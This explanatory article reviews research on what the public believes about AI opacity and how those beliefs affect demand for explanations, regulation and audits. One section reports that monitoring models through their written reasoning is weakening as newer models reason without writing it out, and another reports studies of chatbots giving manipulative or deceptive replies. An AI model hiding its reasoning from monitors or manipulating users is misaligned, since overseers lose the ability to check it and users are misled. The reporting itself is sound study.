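# How Public Beliefs About AI Opacity Shape Demand for Oversight and Explanation

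## What AI opacity is, and what people can believe about it

AI opacity means that people cannot tell how or why an artificial intelligence system produced its output. It matters most when the output affects important decisions, such as who gets a loan, bail or a donor organ. Scholars have written about the causes of opacity since the mid-2010s. Another body of work covers what ordinary people believe about it and whether those beliefs affect how much explanation and outside checking they want. Some of these beliefs are clearly wrong, but governments and companies still have to answer to the people who hold them.

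Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and the lender rejects her within seconds. A machine-learning model (a program whose rules come from statistical patterns in past data rather than from a programmer) has combined her income, payment record and perhaps hundreds of other facts into one number, which fell below the lender's cut-off. Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article that much later work builds on, described three sources of opacity that could keep the applicant from learning why she was rejected. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) summarises them as corporate secrecy, users' technical illiteracy, and the inscrutability of machine-learning systems even to their designers.

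A lender may refuse to say why it rejected an application. Bednarz and Przhedetsky (2023) looked at financial companies in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Australia and concluded that the law allows and even encourages this secrecy. Firms treat their credit-scoring systems as corporate secrets, claim property rights over models and data, and rely on a gap in privacy law for information that counts as "non-personal". This secrecy doesn't make a model hard to understand. Somebody at the lender may know why the application failed, and a regulator with the power to demand the file could find out too.

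Now suppose the lender hands over the file. Most applicants would see some code and a very long list of numbers. The file may contain an explanation, but an applicant who lacks the expertise to find it would need training or someone to read the file for her.

Even a machine-learning engineer might be unable to tell why a model gave a loan applicant a particular score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores predict repayment as well as possible, and nothing in that procedure requires any number, or group of numbers, to match what a person would call a reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, quotes Burrell's description of a mismatch between this sort of optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of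 opacity. A model is opaque in practice if it has too many parts for even a competent person to go through, or if its makers retrain it so often that every review is out of date by the time it appears. It is opaque in principle if no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, but they exempt small models and older AI that follows hand-written rules.

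Complexity is partly a business decision, though this makes it sound unavoidable. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that the company chooses the algorithm, that explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and that useful disclosure is often feasible even when the model itself is hard to explain. For example, without understanding the model's inner workings, the lender could rerun it with a higher income or a better payment record and tell the applicant which change would have got her the loan. The same paper warns against taking claims of technical opacity at face value, since opacity can help a company avoid blame. Such a company benefits when an applicant believes that nobody could know why she scored so low.

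Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they call for different remedies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts her reasoning. A disclosure law addresses secrecy but does very little about complexity. People who mistake the source are therefore likely to ask for the wrong thing. They may demand that a company publish its code when they could learn nothing from the code, or give up on an answer that is already on file.

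### How opaque AI is in late 2026

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions of learned numbers and are the hard case for understanding AI today. Researchers use the term "interpretability" for how well a person can understand how a system reaches its outputs. The usual term in public surveys is "explainability".

Interpretability researchers have made progress. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied the neurons of one openly available model, which are small computing units inside it. They used AI agents to write short, plain-language descriptions of what the neurons respond to. Using only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because a passage about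 Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. Descriptions of single neurons also fall far short of explaining why a model gave one answer rather than another.

Experts disagree sharply about how far such work has got. In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in a blog post that networks are much more readable than the field had assumed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so Hilton's figure is probably best read as a strongly worded opinion.

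The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has meanwhile moved away from the most ambitious goal, which was to fully understand the mechanisms of its models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that the team now gives priority to work with nearer uses in safety, such as tracing why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons also affects what outsiders can know. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, and reading it has been a fairly easy way to monitor them, but newer models need to write it out less. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

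Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, has tracked the same trend. It focuses on oversight, meaning any arrangement in which someone other than the system checks, limits or reverses what the system does. In May 2026 the institute judged that existing oversight techniques "largely work well" on present systems but depend on properties that may not last. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found many of those properties weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The paper also states that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

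A careful person in December 2026 would therefore say that researchers can identify some of what goes on inside a large model and can read part of its reasoning, but that nobody can fully explain its behaviour or verify it in advance. VandeHei and Allen (2026) correctly reported in *Behind the Curtain*, on the news site Axios, that the people building AI admit they don't "fully understand" it. A reader who forgets the word "fully" and remembers the column a week later as "even they don't understand it" has a false belief.

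### What people can believe about it

Most people form a view of AI without having read any of this research. A folk theory is a non-expert's informal explanation of how a system behaves, built from experience, hearsay and media. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) extends the term to experts, who sometimes explain things this way too, and describes how reasonable ideas become folk theories. The phrase "stochastic parrots" came from a broad critique of language models that covered their scale, their training data and the harm that human-sounding text can do. It became a folk theory when people began to use it as a complete account of what a chatbot is. Users also confuse generation with search. Some chatbots do run searches, but the language model composes its text piece by piece from learned probabilities. People who think it is looking things up will be too ready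 to trust a made-up reference.

A folk theory can be crude and still useful. Perry and Ammari interviewed 16 American owners of partly self-driving cars. One said the car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it couldn't see the road beyond. Whether or not the software works that way, the driver could use this theory to know where to be ready to take over.

The fatalistic beliefs concern the limits of knowledge or action. Unknowability is the belief that nobody can know how a system works, and resignation is the belief that nothing one does about it will matter. The two are easy to confuse because people may shrug in an interview to express either one, but a person can hold one without the other. The loan applicant might be certain that the lender knows exactly why it refused her, and also that complaining is a waste of time. Her neighbour might think that nobody understands these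 models and, for that reason, write to a member of parliament to demand a ban.

The two beliefs also depend on different facts. Unknowability is a claim about systems and the people who study them. It is false of a small credit model whose owner keeps it secret, and it exaggerates something true about large language models. Resignation is a claim about power, so discoveries about a model's internal workings can't settle it. It depends on whether the applicant has somewhere to appeal and whether anyone there can change the result. European data protection law, for example, foresees a "right to explanation" for consumers who face automated decisions, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020) notes that the right's reach and enforceability are in dispute. Perry and Ammari found that the drivers in their study had no good way to check their theories about the system and no meaningful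 way to influence it. The study's sixteen volunteers, twelve of them in Teslas, can't represent drivers in general, and the study did not set out to measure resignation. Still, a driver in that position who believed that nothing she did would affect the software would be close to right.

Other beliefs are about one's own understanding. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a system, and tested knowledge is how well they answer factual questions about it. Overconfidence is felt understanding that exceeds tested knowledge or the ability to explain. A man who rates his understanding of chatbots at six out of seven and then answers three of ten questions correctly looks overconfident, but the two scores are on different scales and cannot be compared directly. Researchers can instead compare where he ranks on each, or ask him to explain the system step by step and then rate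 himself again. Psychologists use the second method to study the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to think one understands how something works until one has to explain it. The correct answers to test questions can also change. "Chatbots cannot search the web" was a fair description of ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 but is false of most such products now, so a person can answer incorrectly because their knowledge is out of date.

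A person can be both overconfident and fatalistic about understanding AI. Many people could be quite sure, after reading only a headline, that AI is a black box to everyone. With only a survey question such as "How well do you understand AI?", researchers could not tell whether a high answer came from someone who thinks AI is simple or from someone who thinks the only thing to know about AI is that no one understands it.

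### What the beliefs might lead people to want

Four outcomes matter for policy. People may want explanations, which they can show by asking for them or by giving something up to get them. They may support regulation. They may trust audits, which are structured examinations of a system against stated criteria, carried out by its maker or an outside body. A certification label is a mark that shows the public a system has passed an audit. Finally, people may accept opaque systems, meaning only that they use them or put up with them. Acceptance is therefore different from perceived legitimacy, the belief that a decision is rightful, and from normative legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision is in fact justified.

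The beliefs give reason to doubt that these outcomes rise and fall together as parts of one general wariness about AI. Believing that AI is unknowable, in particular, could push people in opposite directions.

| Belief | Wanting explanations | Supporting regulation | Trusting audits | Accepting opaque systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowability, taken as a sign of danger | No clear prediction | Higher, above all for bans and limits | No clear prediction | Lower |
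| Unknowability, taken as a sign of futility | Lower | Lower for transparency rules | Lower | No clear prediction |
| Resignation | Lower | Lower | Lower | Higher in conduct, without approval |
| Overconfidence | Lower | Lower | Less demand for audits, whatever the trust in them | Higher |

Someone who thinks that nobody understands a system may conclude that nobody should deploy it. Another person with the same belief may decide that any explanation would be made up and that an auditor would understand the system no better than anyone else. People who feel resigned can be expected to keep using systems they dislike, so usage figures would overstate public consent. Overconfident people, who think they already understand a system, can be expected to see little need for anyone to check it. This last prediction seems the weakest, because it assumes that their mistaken beliefs are reassuring.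 Someone who is wrongly certain that a chatbot passes every conversation to the police is also overconfident, but will presumably want more checks.

These predictions are about causes, but most of the available evidence comes from surveys, which measure belief and demand at the same time. If people who call AI unknowable also favour strict laws, the belief may have produced the demand, or distrust of large companies may have produced both. People who already wanted strict laws may also have adopted "nobody understands it" as an argument for them. Researchers can test for causes better with an experiment in which they tell a random half of the participants that even the designers cannot explain a system, then compare what the two halves ask for. Even then, the message may change more than that one belief, because participants may also conclude that the designers were reckless to release something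 they could not explain.

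## Interviews and open-ended answers: the theories people hold

A survey with fixed answers can only measure the beliefs its designers thought to ask about. To find out which beliefs exist, researchers have mostly let people talk. In a typical interview, they ask about a time a system did something surprising and why the person thinks it happened. In a think-aloud session, the person says what she is thinking as she uses the product in front of a researcher. Some teams instead ask for written answers to an open-ended survey question.

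These methods produce a lot of text, which researchers turn into folk theories by labeling remarks and then grouping the labels, a process called coding. One driver told Perry and Ammari that her car had braked suddenly at 75 miles an hour on a freeway. She suspected that it had misread the shadow of an overpass. A coder might label that remark "misread a shadow" and later group it with other remarks about what the car can and can't detect. Perry and Ammari sorted the theories into two groups, one about the car's perception and one about how it makes decisions. They acknowledge that researchers construct such themes rather than just finding them in the transcripts.

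Two coders may also read the same answer differently. Dreston, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum, in *What Is an Algorithm?*, analysed open-ended answers from 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their coders reached 0.98 on whether someone had expressed a lack of knowledge, but only 0.63 on whether someone had described an algorithm as if it were human. One main finding is that users in both countries don't see themselves as active in their dealings with algorithms. Agreement on the labels for active and passive users was only 0.59 and 0.63, so this finding is less secure than readers might assume from the sample size.

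Research teams also sort their material differently. *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* (Gagrčin, Naab and Grub, 2024) reviewed 169 studies and concluded that the field lacks a cohesive framework. One team may call a theory "exploitative" where another calls it an "economic orientation", so it would be a mistake to read much into two teams both arriving at five theories.

### The hidden news feed

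This research grew out of social media, above all Facebook's News Feed, where an algorithm picks and orders the posts each user sees. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published a study of 40 Facebook users, some of whom had no idea that posts were being selected. Bucher (2016) listed it among the few studies so far of "algorithm awareness". The 2015 paper's title, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]", quotes a participant who had apparently put a friend's missing posts down to the friendship. People in that position also have a folk theory, but it is about their friends. They have no reason to ask Facebook for an explanation because, as far as they know, Facebook hasn't decided anything.

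Eslami and colleagues (2016), in *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, then asked how people think the selection works. They interviewed 40 Facebook users in a laboratory before, during and after showing them alternative versions of the algorithm's output, and identified ten folk theories. Participants who used an interface with "seams", or visible hints about what the automation is doing, quickly developed theories. Participants also made plans based on their theories. The sample wasn't random, so there may be more than ten theories, and the interviews can't show which are common. The seams result suggests that fairly small design choices affect what users believe, and that users who see no seams may never wonder how the selection works.

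Bucher introduced the term "algorithmic imaginary" for people's ideas about what algorithms are, what they should be and how they work. The term also covers how these ideas can help to shape the algorithm. For example, if users believe that the feed favours posts with many comments, they may comment more on posts by the friends they want to see. The system then learns from those comments, which makes the belief somewhat truer.

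Bucher also found that people who knew about data collection could still feel uneasy when an algorithm used their data. *Making sense of algorithmic profiling* (Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who knows Facebook's practices well but still dislikes seeing pictures of an ex-partner in the feed. A better explanation of the algorithm would do little to ease that user's discomfort.

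Folk theories also go out of date, so an interview may not reflect what someone believes later. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, studied LGBTQ+ users with particular reasons to care about how they came across online. These users had to keep revising their theories because the platforms kept changing.

Some scholars object to calling these beliefs mistakes. *Making Sense of Algorithm* (2025) describes users' imaginaries as the fullest understanding people can reach through their own dealings with a system, while accepting that they may be incomplete and distorted. This is a fair point about blame, since nobody can reasonably criticise a driver for not knowing what the manufacturer won't tell her. But her beliefs may still be false, and she could crash if she acts on them.

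### Five theories in Norway and five in Germany

Ytre-Arne and Moe (2021), in *Folk theories of algorithms*, used a large survey of Norwegian adults rather than small groups of volunteers. They examined how people perceived the good and bad consequences of algorithms in the media, and found five folk theories, in which algorithms are confining, practical, reductive, intangible or exploitative.

Only "practical" is a favorable label. On a plain reading of the others, someone who calls algorithms confining fears that they limit what he sees, someone who calls them reductive thinks they reduce a person to a few crude traits, and someone who calls them exploitative is thinking about who makes the money. A person could make all three complaints while feeling quite sure of how the system works, and could want regulation for reasons unrelated to opacity.

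The intangible theory is the closest to opacity and the hardest to interpret. Someone who says "I can't get hold of this" might mean that they can't, that ordinary users can't, or that nobody can. Only the last is the belief that AI is unknowable. An interviewer can ask which one a person means, but a researcher reading a written survey answer has to guess.

Ytre-Arne and Moe call the attitude that runs through all five theories "digital irritation". As Büchi and colleagues summarise it, many Norwegians found algorithms irritating but ultimately unavoidable. Ytre-Arne and Moe prefer "irritation" to "resignation", even though "unavoidable" sounds resigned, because they see irritated users as more active than resigned ones. People who are still annoyed presumably still want something better.

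Researchers in Germany interviewed 30 internet users and identified five theories about algorithms: that they serve companies' economic interests, respond to the user's own interactions, favour whatever is popular, sort people into categories, or do something like thinking. The researchers then wrote 19 statements that stayed close to the interviewees' explanations and put them to 331 people, with quotas for age, gender and education to make the sample resemble the German population. Four of the theories had support in this wider group. The "algorithmic thinking" theory did not, and the researchers thought this was probably because it makes inaccurate assumptions about what algorithms can do.

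That explanation seems incomplete. People hold plenty of inaccurate beliefs, so a theory's inaccuracy can make it unpopular only if most people recognize it. The judgment that the theory is inaccurate is also dated. The idea that an algorithm thinks was a poor description of the systems that sorted search results and news feeds, but it is a more plausible description of a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

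The German list has no equivalent of "intangible", probably more because the studies asked different questions than because the two countries differ. The German researchers wanted to know how people think algorithms work, and they found five explanations. Ytre-Arne and Moe were interested in the consequences of algorithms, and most of the responses they got were complaints.

### Resignation and where it comes from

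The idea of digital irritation is partly a response to earlier work on digital resignation. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow use the term to describe people who would like to control what companies know about them but feel that they can't. People who don't care what a social network knows about them are indifferent rather than resigned, though they may click "accept" just as quickly. Draper and Turow consider resignation a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Their concept is about personal data, so it is narrower than the general belief that nothing one does about a system will matter.

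The word "cultivation" suggests that companies make people feel helpless on purpose. Draper was more cautious in an interview on a University of Sydney website, where she left open whether the efforts are deliberate and stressed the consequences of a privacy landscape that people can barely navigate. That still leaves the claim that companies' practices cause the feeling of helplessness.

Starting in late 2019, Büchi and colleagues had 292 American Facebook users open two pages listing the interests and categories the company had inferred about them for advertising. Reaching these pages took at least seven steps from the home screen, and only 21% of the participants had ever visited the first and 13% the second. "I imagine they know a lot more than that page shows," one participant wrote. Some participants seemed to have assumed that Facebook knew everything, and were surprised that their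 profiles were crude or wrong.

A company that makes such a page hard to find may therefore leave users with an exaggerated idea of its power, and people who think a company knows everything have some reason to stop trying to control it. But Büchi and colleagues didn't vary how hard the pages were to find, and the reactions they collected ranged from shock to indifference. Their results are consistent with Draper and Turow's claim but don't show that the seven steps made anyone resigned.

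The claim that people become resigned when companies don't respond doesn't fit one of Perry and Ammari's sixteen drivers well. He could press a button that sent a recording of a problem to the manufacturer's engineers, but the car didn't show him what the recording contained or what happened to it. His car kept jerking at the gravel road to his house, and he kept pressing the button. The car eventually handled the road better after an update, but he never learned whether his reports had contributed. He was the only driver who described using the button, so the claim may still be right about some of the others.

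Resignation also appears where hardly any company could have cultivated it. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Austria about two systems, including an algorithm for the public employment agency that never went into live use. Some participants said they probably wouldn't care about such a system even if it were used on them, because it didn't interest them or because they thought their voice would be irrelevant. One job-seeker felt that the system represented the agency's interests. People can't have learned this from using the algorithm, and years of dealing with employment offices seem a likelier source. Draper and Turow may be right about Facebook and still have identified only one of several causes. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of new users prominent controls and the other half hard-to-find ones, then asking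 everyone some months later how much they think they can change.

### What people make of chatbots and cars

Most of the social media studies dealt with systems that work out of sight. By contrast, people talk to chatbots directly and are inside their cars when the cars brake, so they notice when something goes wrong and have to make sense of it right away.

In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro asked 20 participants to use ChatGPT 3.5 and experience its "nonsensical hallucinations", meaningless replies to an ordinary request. Participants who had studied computer science or regularly used language models thought these replies were errors, while novices thought the model was producing them of its own accord. ChatGPT had seemed soothing and polite, then abruptly came across as an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might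 be hostile to humankind.

People who see the output as an error will wonder what went wrong and who should fix it, while people who see it as an act will wonder why the model did it and what it might do next. The study can't show that experience causes the first, calmer reading, because people who find chatbots eerie may avoid using them. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model now. The experienced users were right to see a burst of meaningless text as an error, but the same habit could make them too relaxed about a system that carries out long tasks on its own.

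Chat logs can be used to check what people say in interviews. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates sent or received between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of whether a student used it more the following week, ahead of any kind of completed task. The researchers think that students are rewarded when a failed exchange gets repaired. Perhaps, instead, only committed students point out mistakes and so receive apologies. Either way, these students kept using a system that had just been wrong, and an apology is no evidence that anyone has found out why it was wrong.

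The car owners held conflicting theories, though several could be true at once because their cars and software differed. One thought his car froze in cities because it was sensing too many things at the same time. Another thought his struggled on the empty roads of Montana and North Dakota because it had too little input. A third believed his car dodged only objects that looked like traffic cones, and a fourth thought his could sense pedestrians hidden from a human driver.

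Even this inventive group couldn't explain "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. One driver guessed at an optical illusion in the front camera but admitted that he hadn't worked it out. Another offered no mechanism but decided not to trust the system on snow. None of the sixteen knew whether other drivers had the same trouble in the same places, although the manufacturer could presumably see this in data from all its cars. Only one Tesla owner could get her car's logs, thanks to Californian privacy law, and she hadn't looked at them until the researchers asked.

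This helps explain why folk theories of cars can stay wrong for so long. A driver can test a theory about hills by driving over more of them, but to test a theory about shadows and cameras she would need to know what the camera recorded. She is also unlikely to notice a pattern that only shows up across a thousand cars.

### Who gets the blame

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, asked people who was responsible when a chatbot behaved badly. They were studying "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that steer users into things they might not otherwise do. The 34 participants read eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply, and said whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants who noticed nothing then heard a short definition of the pattern. Some participants held companies and developers responsible,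 some the model and some the user, and they often described responsibility as shared or unclear. The definition may have influenced some of these answers, since people who heard it learned that there was manipulation to find.

Participants noticed some patterns much more often than others. When the chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, 31 of the 34 noticed. Only 15 noticed the pattern in the scenario about opaque training data sources. People may object strongly to opacity when a researcher raises it but not notice it in ordinary use. Participants' ratings of their own AI knowledge were not clearly related to how many patterns they recognised.

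A folk theory often implies who is at fault. If a false answer is an error, the maker should have prevented it. If the model acted of its own accord, it is at least partly to blame, and the natural demand is to restrict it or switch it off. If the user asked a careless question or chose the wrong setting, the company may owe nobody anything. These links are plausible, but neither Rapp and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested whether changing someone's theory changes whom they blame.

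Researchers who use the word "deceptive" may also lead participants to look for a deceiver. In *People's Perceptions of LLM-generated Deceptive Behaviour*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about ChatGPT. They treat false or misleading output as a "banal" kind of deceptive behaviour, whereas the experienced users in the study by Rapp and colleagues saw it only as a malfunction.

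Manufacturers also have theories of blame, and they have more power to spread them. One Tesla owner told Perry and Ammari about a news report of a crash that the company had attributed to the driver's choice of the shortest following distance. She used some features less as a result, but said that everyone in her area chose that setting because other cars would otherwise keep pulling into the gap. The company blamed one driver, but given what she described, a regulator might also want to ask why the car offered a setting that local traffic made almost compulsory.

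### What people ask to be told

Schmude and colleagues let participants ask the interview questions. They recruited 24 people with little or no experience of algorithms, including job-seekers, counsellors, retired people and care workers, and showed each of them one of two systems. One was an employment algorithm that would have scored job-seekers' chances of finding work from facts such as age, education and nationality, to help counsellors decide on support. The other was a wristband for elderly people that detects falls and tracks sleep, movement and eating. Each participant had half an hour to question a researcher about the system before voting on whether to adopt it. For the second fifteen minutes, they also had a list of questions drawn from AI developers and designers.

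Before they saw the experts' list, participants tended to ask about a system's purpose and use. Across the whole session they asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system and 28 about how it would fit into existing organisations, including how anyone could correct it. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked about a right of appeal. Many of the more technical questions came up only after participants had read the list, but they mostly asked unprompted which facts the employment algorithm considered and why. One counsellor asked what the "regional labour market" variable meant, learned that it also stood in for where a person lived, and called it discriminatory.

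When these people asked for an explanation, they often wanted a justification. The employment algorithm was a logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical model whose weights an expert can read, so complexity was not the main obstacle. No advance in interpretability could have helped a job-seeker understand why the agency wanted the scores. A company that responds to a demand for explanation by publishing technical details may be providing information that few people wanted.

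Questions also varied with how risky a system looked. People who saw high risks asked why anyone wanted to deploy it, and people who saw low risks asked how it worked, including whether they could shower with the wristband on. Eleven of the twelve participants who discussed the wristband voted for it. The employment algorithm got five votes in favour and six against, and one participant declined to vote. Because the two systems differed in many ways, the study can't show that perceived risk alone changed what people asked.

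Receiving answers did little to make participants feel they understood the system better. At first, only four of the 24 said they didn't understand it well, and one retired participant attributed a high rating to television programmes about AI watched on sleepless nights. After the answers, four people rated their understanding higher, six rated it lower and most didn't change their rating. "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it," said one job-seeker. Nine participants nevertheless became more confident in their decision, with no apparent connection to whether they felt they understood more. An agency that only wanted to win people over could count this rise in confidence as a success.

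Several participants tried to rely on other people's judgement. They wanted to know what the job centre's employees or their own families thought, and one asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Schmude and colleagues call this "outsourcing" understanding and warn that it can make people too dependent on whoever they ask. It is also sensible when people have half an hour to learn about a system. People rely on doctors and surveyors in the same way, and an audit would let them rely on an auditor here, if they trusted the auditor.

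### Why these studies can't count beliefs

Samples of 16, 20, 24 or 34 people are useful for finding out which theories exist, but far too small to show how common each one is. The way some participants were recruited makes this problem worse. Perry and Ammari found drivers through Reddit, Twitter, Facebook and flyers at charging stations, and thirteen of their sixteen participants were men. Schmude and colleagues recruited from one employment organisation and one apartment complex in the same region. A theory that comes up in such interviews may be rare nationally, as "algorithmic thinking" seems to be in Germany.

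Interviews are also weak evidence about causes. One driver thought his car handled crowds badly, and he didn't use the autopilot near a busy boardwalk. Perry and Ammari say his theory shaped his driving. He may equally have been nervous about crowds already, and come up with the theory when an interviewer asked him to explain his driving.

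## Surveys of what people know and what they think they know

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI chatbot is doing when it answers a question. They weighted the sample to match the adult population and published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?* In the survey, 45% thought the chatbot looks up an exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that the chatbot guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned.

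Random guessing among four options would produce 25% correct answers, and 28% exceeds that by about the poll's margin of error (3.2 points). But respondents weren't guessing at random, since seven times as many chose the database as the hidden writer. The four shares add up to 100%, so the figures don't show how many people had no idea. Since 42% had never used a chatbot, some respondents had probably never considered the question before and picked whatever sounded most like other computers. The 45% is best read as the share who found a database lookup the most plausible of the four explanations, and the share who believed it before the survey is probably smaller.

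Using chatbots doesn't seem to help people answer this question. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. This makes sense, because a user who asks for the capital of Peru sees "Lima" whether the system looked it up or predicted it.

Frequent users did do better on how chatbots learn to write. Of all respondents, 39% correctly answered that the AI had read huge amounts of text, 33% thought programmers had written down rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This last answer is partly right because, as Lin explains, developers follow the main training with a stage that uses curated pairs of instructions and responses.

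Searchlight also asked what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", and 51% knew that it means making things up. Another 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind. The question partly tested vocabulary. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* and asked about both the term and the problem itself. Only about 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question, and 74% that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Just over half had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. Many people evidently know about the problem without knowing the term.

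### Whether the database answer is still wrong

Many chatbots can now search the web, although a language model on its own has no table of answers to look up. The software around the model sends a query and adds the pages it finds to the model's input, and the model then writes a reply. Lin therefore distinguishes between what a model learned in training, what is in the current conversation, and what it can retrieve from outside. Someone who picked the database answer in 2025 may have been thinking loosely of web search.

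Participants interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often held the same theory, assuming that chatbots rephrase online sources or search databases. A comment that Quinnipiac University (2025) published with an April 2025 poll warned that chatbots are text generators, not search engines. That is true of the model but misleading about a product that both generates text and searches.

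The "correct" answer is also incomplete. Lin considers calling chatbots "just next-token prediction" (a token is a word or part of one) the same kind of mistake as calling them "stochastic parrots". A chatbot that runs a search and, based on the results, runs another is still predicting tokens at every step, but someone who knew only that would have a poor idea of what it can do.

Even so, "looking up the exact answer in a database" is still a wrong description of a chatbot that searches the web. A search usually returns pages, which may be false or irrelevant, and the model can misread a good one. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access made chatbots more useful for some prompts but also amplified misinformation. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims then spreading online. Its *Quarterly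 AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard picked claims on controversial topics, so ordinary questions probably produce fewer errors.

Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, but the Wisconsin survey gives some reason for doubt. Eom and colleagues asked whether an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. About 68% disagreed, 9% agreed and 24% took the middle option. Even if everyone who didn't disagree also believed in the database, they would make up only about a third of adults, well short of the 45% who held that belief in Searchlight's survey. If the two samples describe the same public, at least one adult in ten thinks chatbots look things up and also thinks they can make things up. People can believe an answer was looked up and still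 know that the source may be wrong. Searchlight's open data would allow a more direct check, because the same respondents answered the question about hallucination.

The belief may come from where people encounter AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 65% of US adults at least sometimes see AI summaries in their search results. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. A tool that appears at the top of a search page and does a search engine's job will look like a search engine. But if use were the main cause, regular users should hold the belief more often than other people, and in Searchlight's data they don't.

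### Who holds misconceptions

*Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context* (Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese, 2021) reports a Dutch survey with more detail on who misunderstands algorithms. In the summer of 2019, years before ChatGPT, 2,106 people marked five statements about algorithms in the media as true or false. The researchers considered all five false.

| Statement | Share who marked it true |
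|---|---|
| Algorithms are completely independent, without human influence | 54% |
| Algorithms always operate neutrally and are free of bias | 53% |
| Algorithms can solve every problem in society | 44% |
| Algorithms have the same level of critical reasoning and intelligence as humans | 54% |
| Algorithms will replace human workers in the media sector | 64% |

Education made the largest difference. Among people with the least schooling, 68% thought algorithms were free of bias, compared with 31% of the most educated. Women held every misconception more often than men, and people over 55 held most of them more often than people under 35. Respondents who had no source of information about algorithms did especially badly, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender and education. People who had learned from the media or their own experience did better, and those who relied on friends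 and family did slightly worse.

The format makes some of these results hard to trust. Because every statement was false, anyone who tends to agree with survey statements would appear to hold all five misconceptions, and anyone who tends to disagree would get a perfect score. If people had answered by tossing a coin, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the number of wrong answers would have been about 1.1, but Zarouali and colleagues report 1.75. An unusually large number of people must therefore have got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Those habits would produce this pattern, but so would a real divide between informed and uninformed people. However, 74% of those who marked all five statements true had no source of information, so many of them probably had no firm beliefs about algorithms.

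Zarouali and colleagues acknowledge that some of the statements may become true. The one about media workers was a prediction, so nobody could have known in 2019 that it was false.

### What people say they understand

Americans have heard much more about AI than they had a few years ago. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, in which 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% had heard or read a lot, up from 26% in 2022. Nearly all of that increase came before 2025, when the figure was already 47%. Awareness of chatbots rose later and faster. The share who had heard a lot about them grew from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in 2026.

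Pew also asked, for the first time, which technology comes to mind first when people think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and only 3% search engines. People answering a question about "how AI works" therefore have different technologies in mind. Someone thinking of a chatbot and someone thinking of a science-fiction robot may both say they understand AI fairly well, and a researcher who averages their answers is combining views about two different things. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, lists the varied and shifting concept of AI among the field's basic difficulties.

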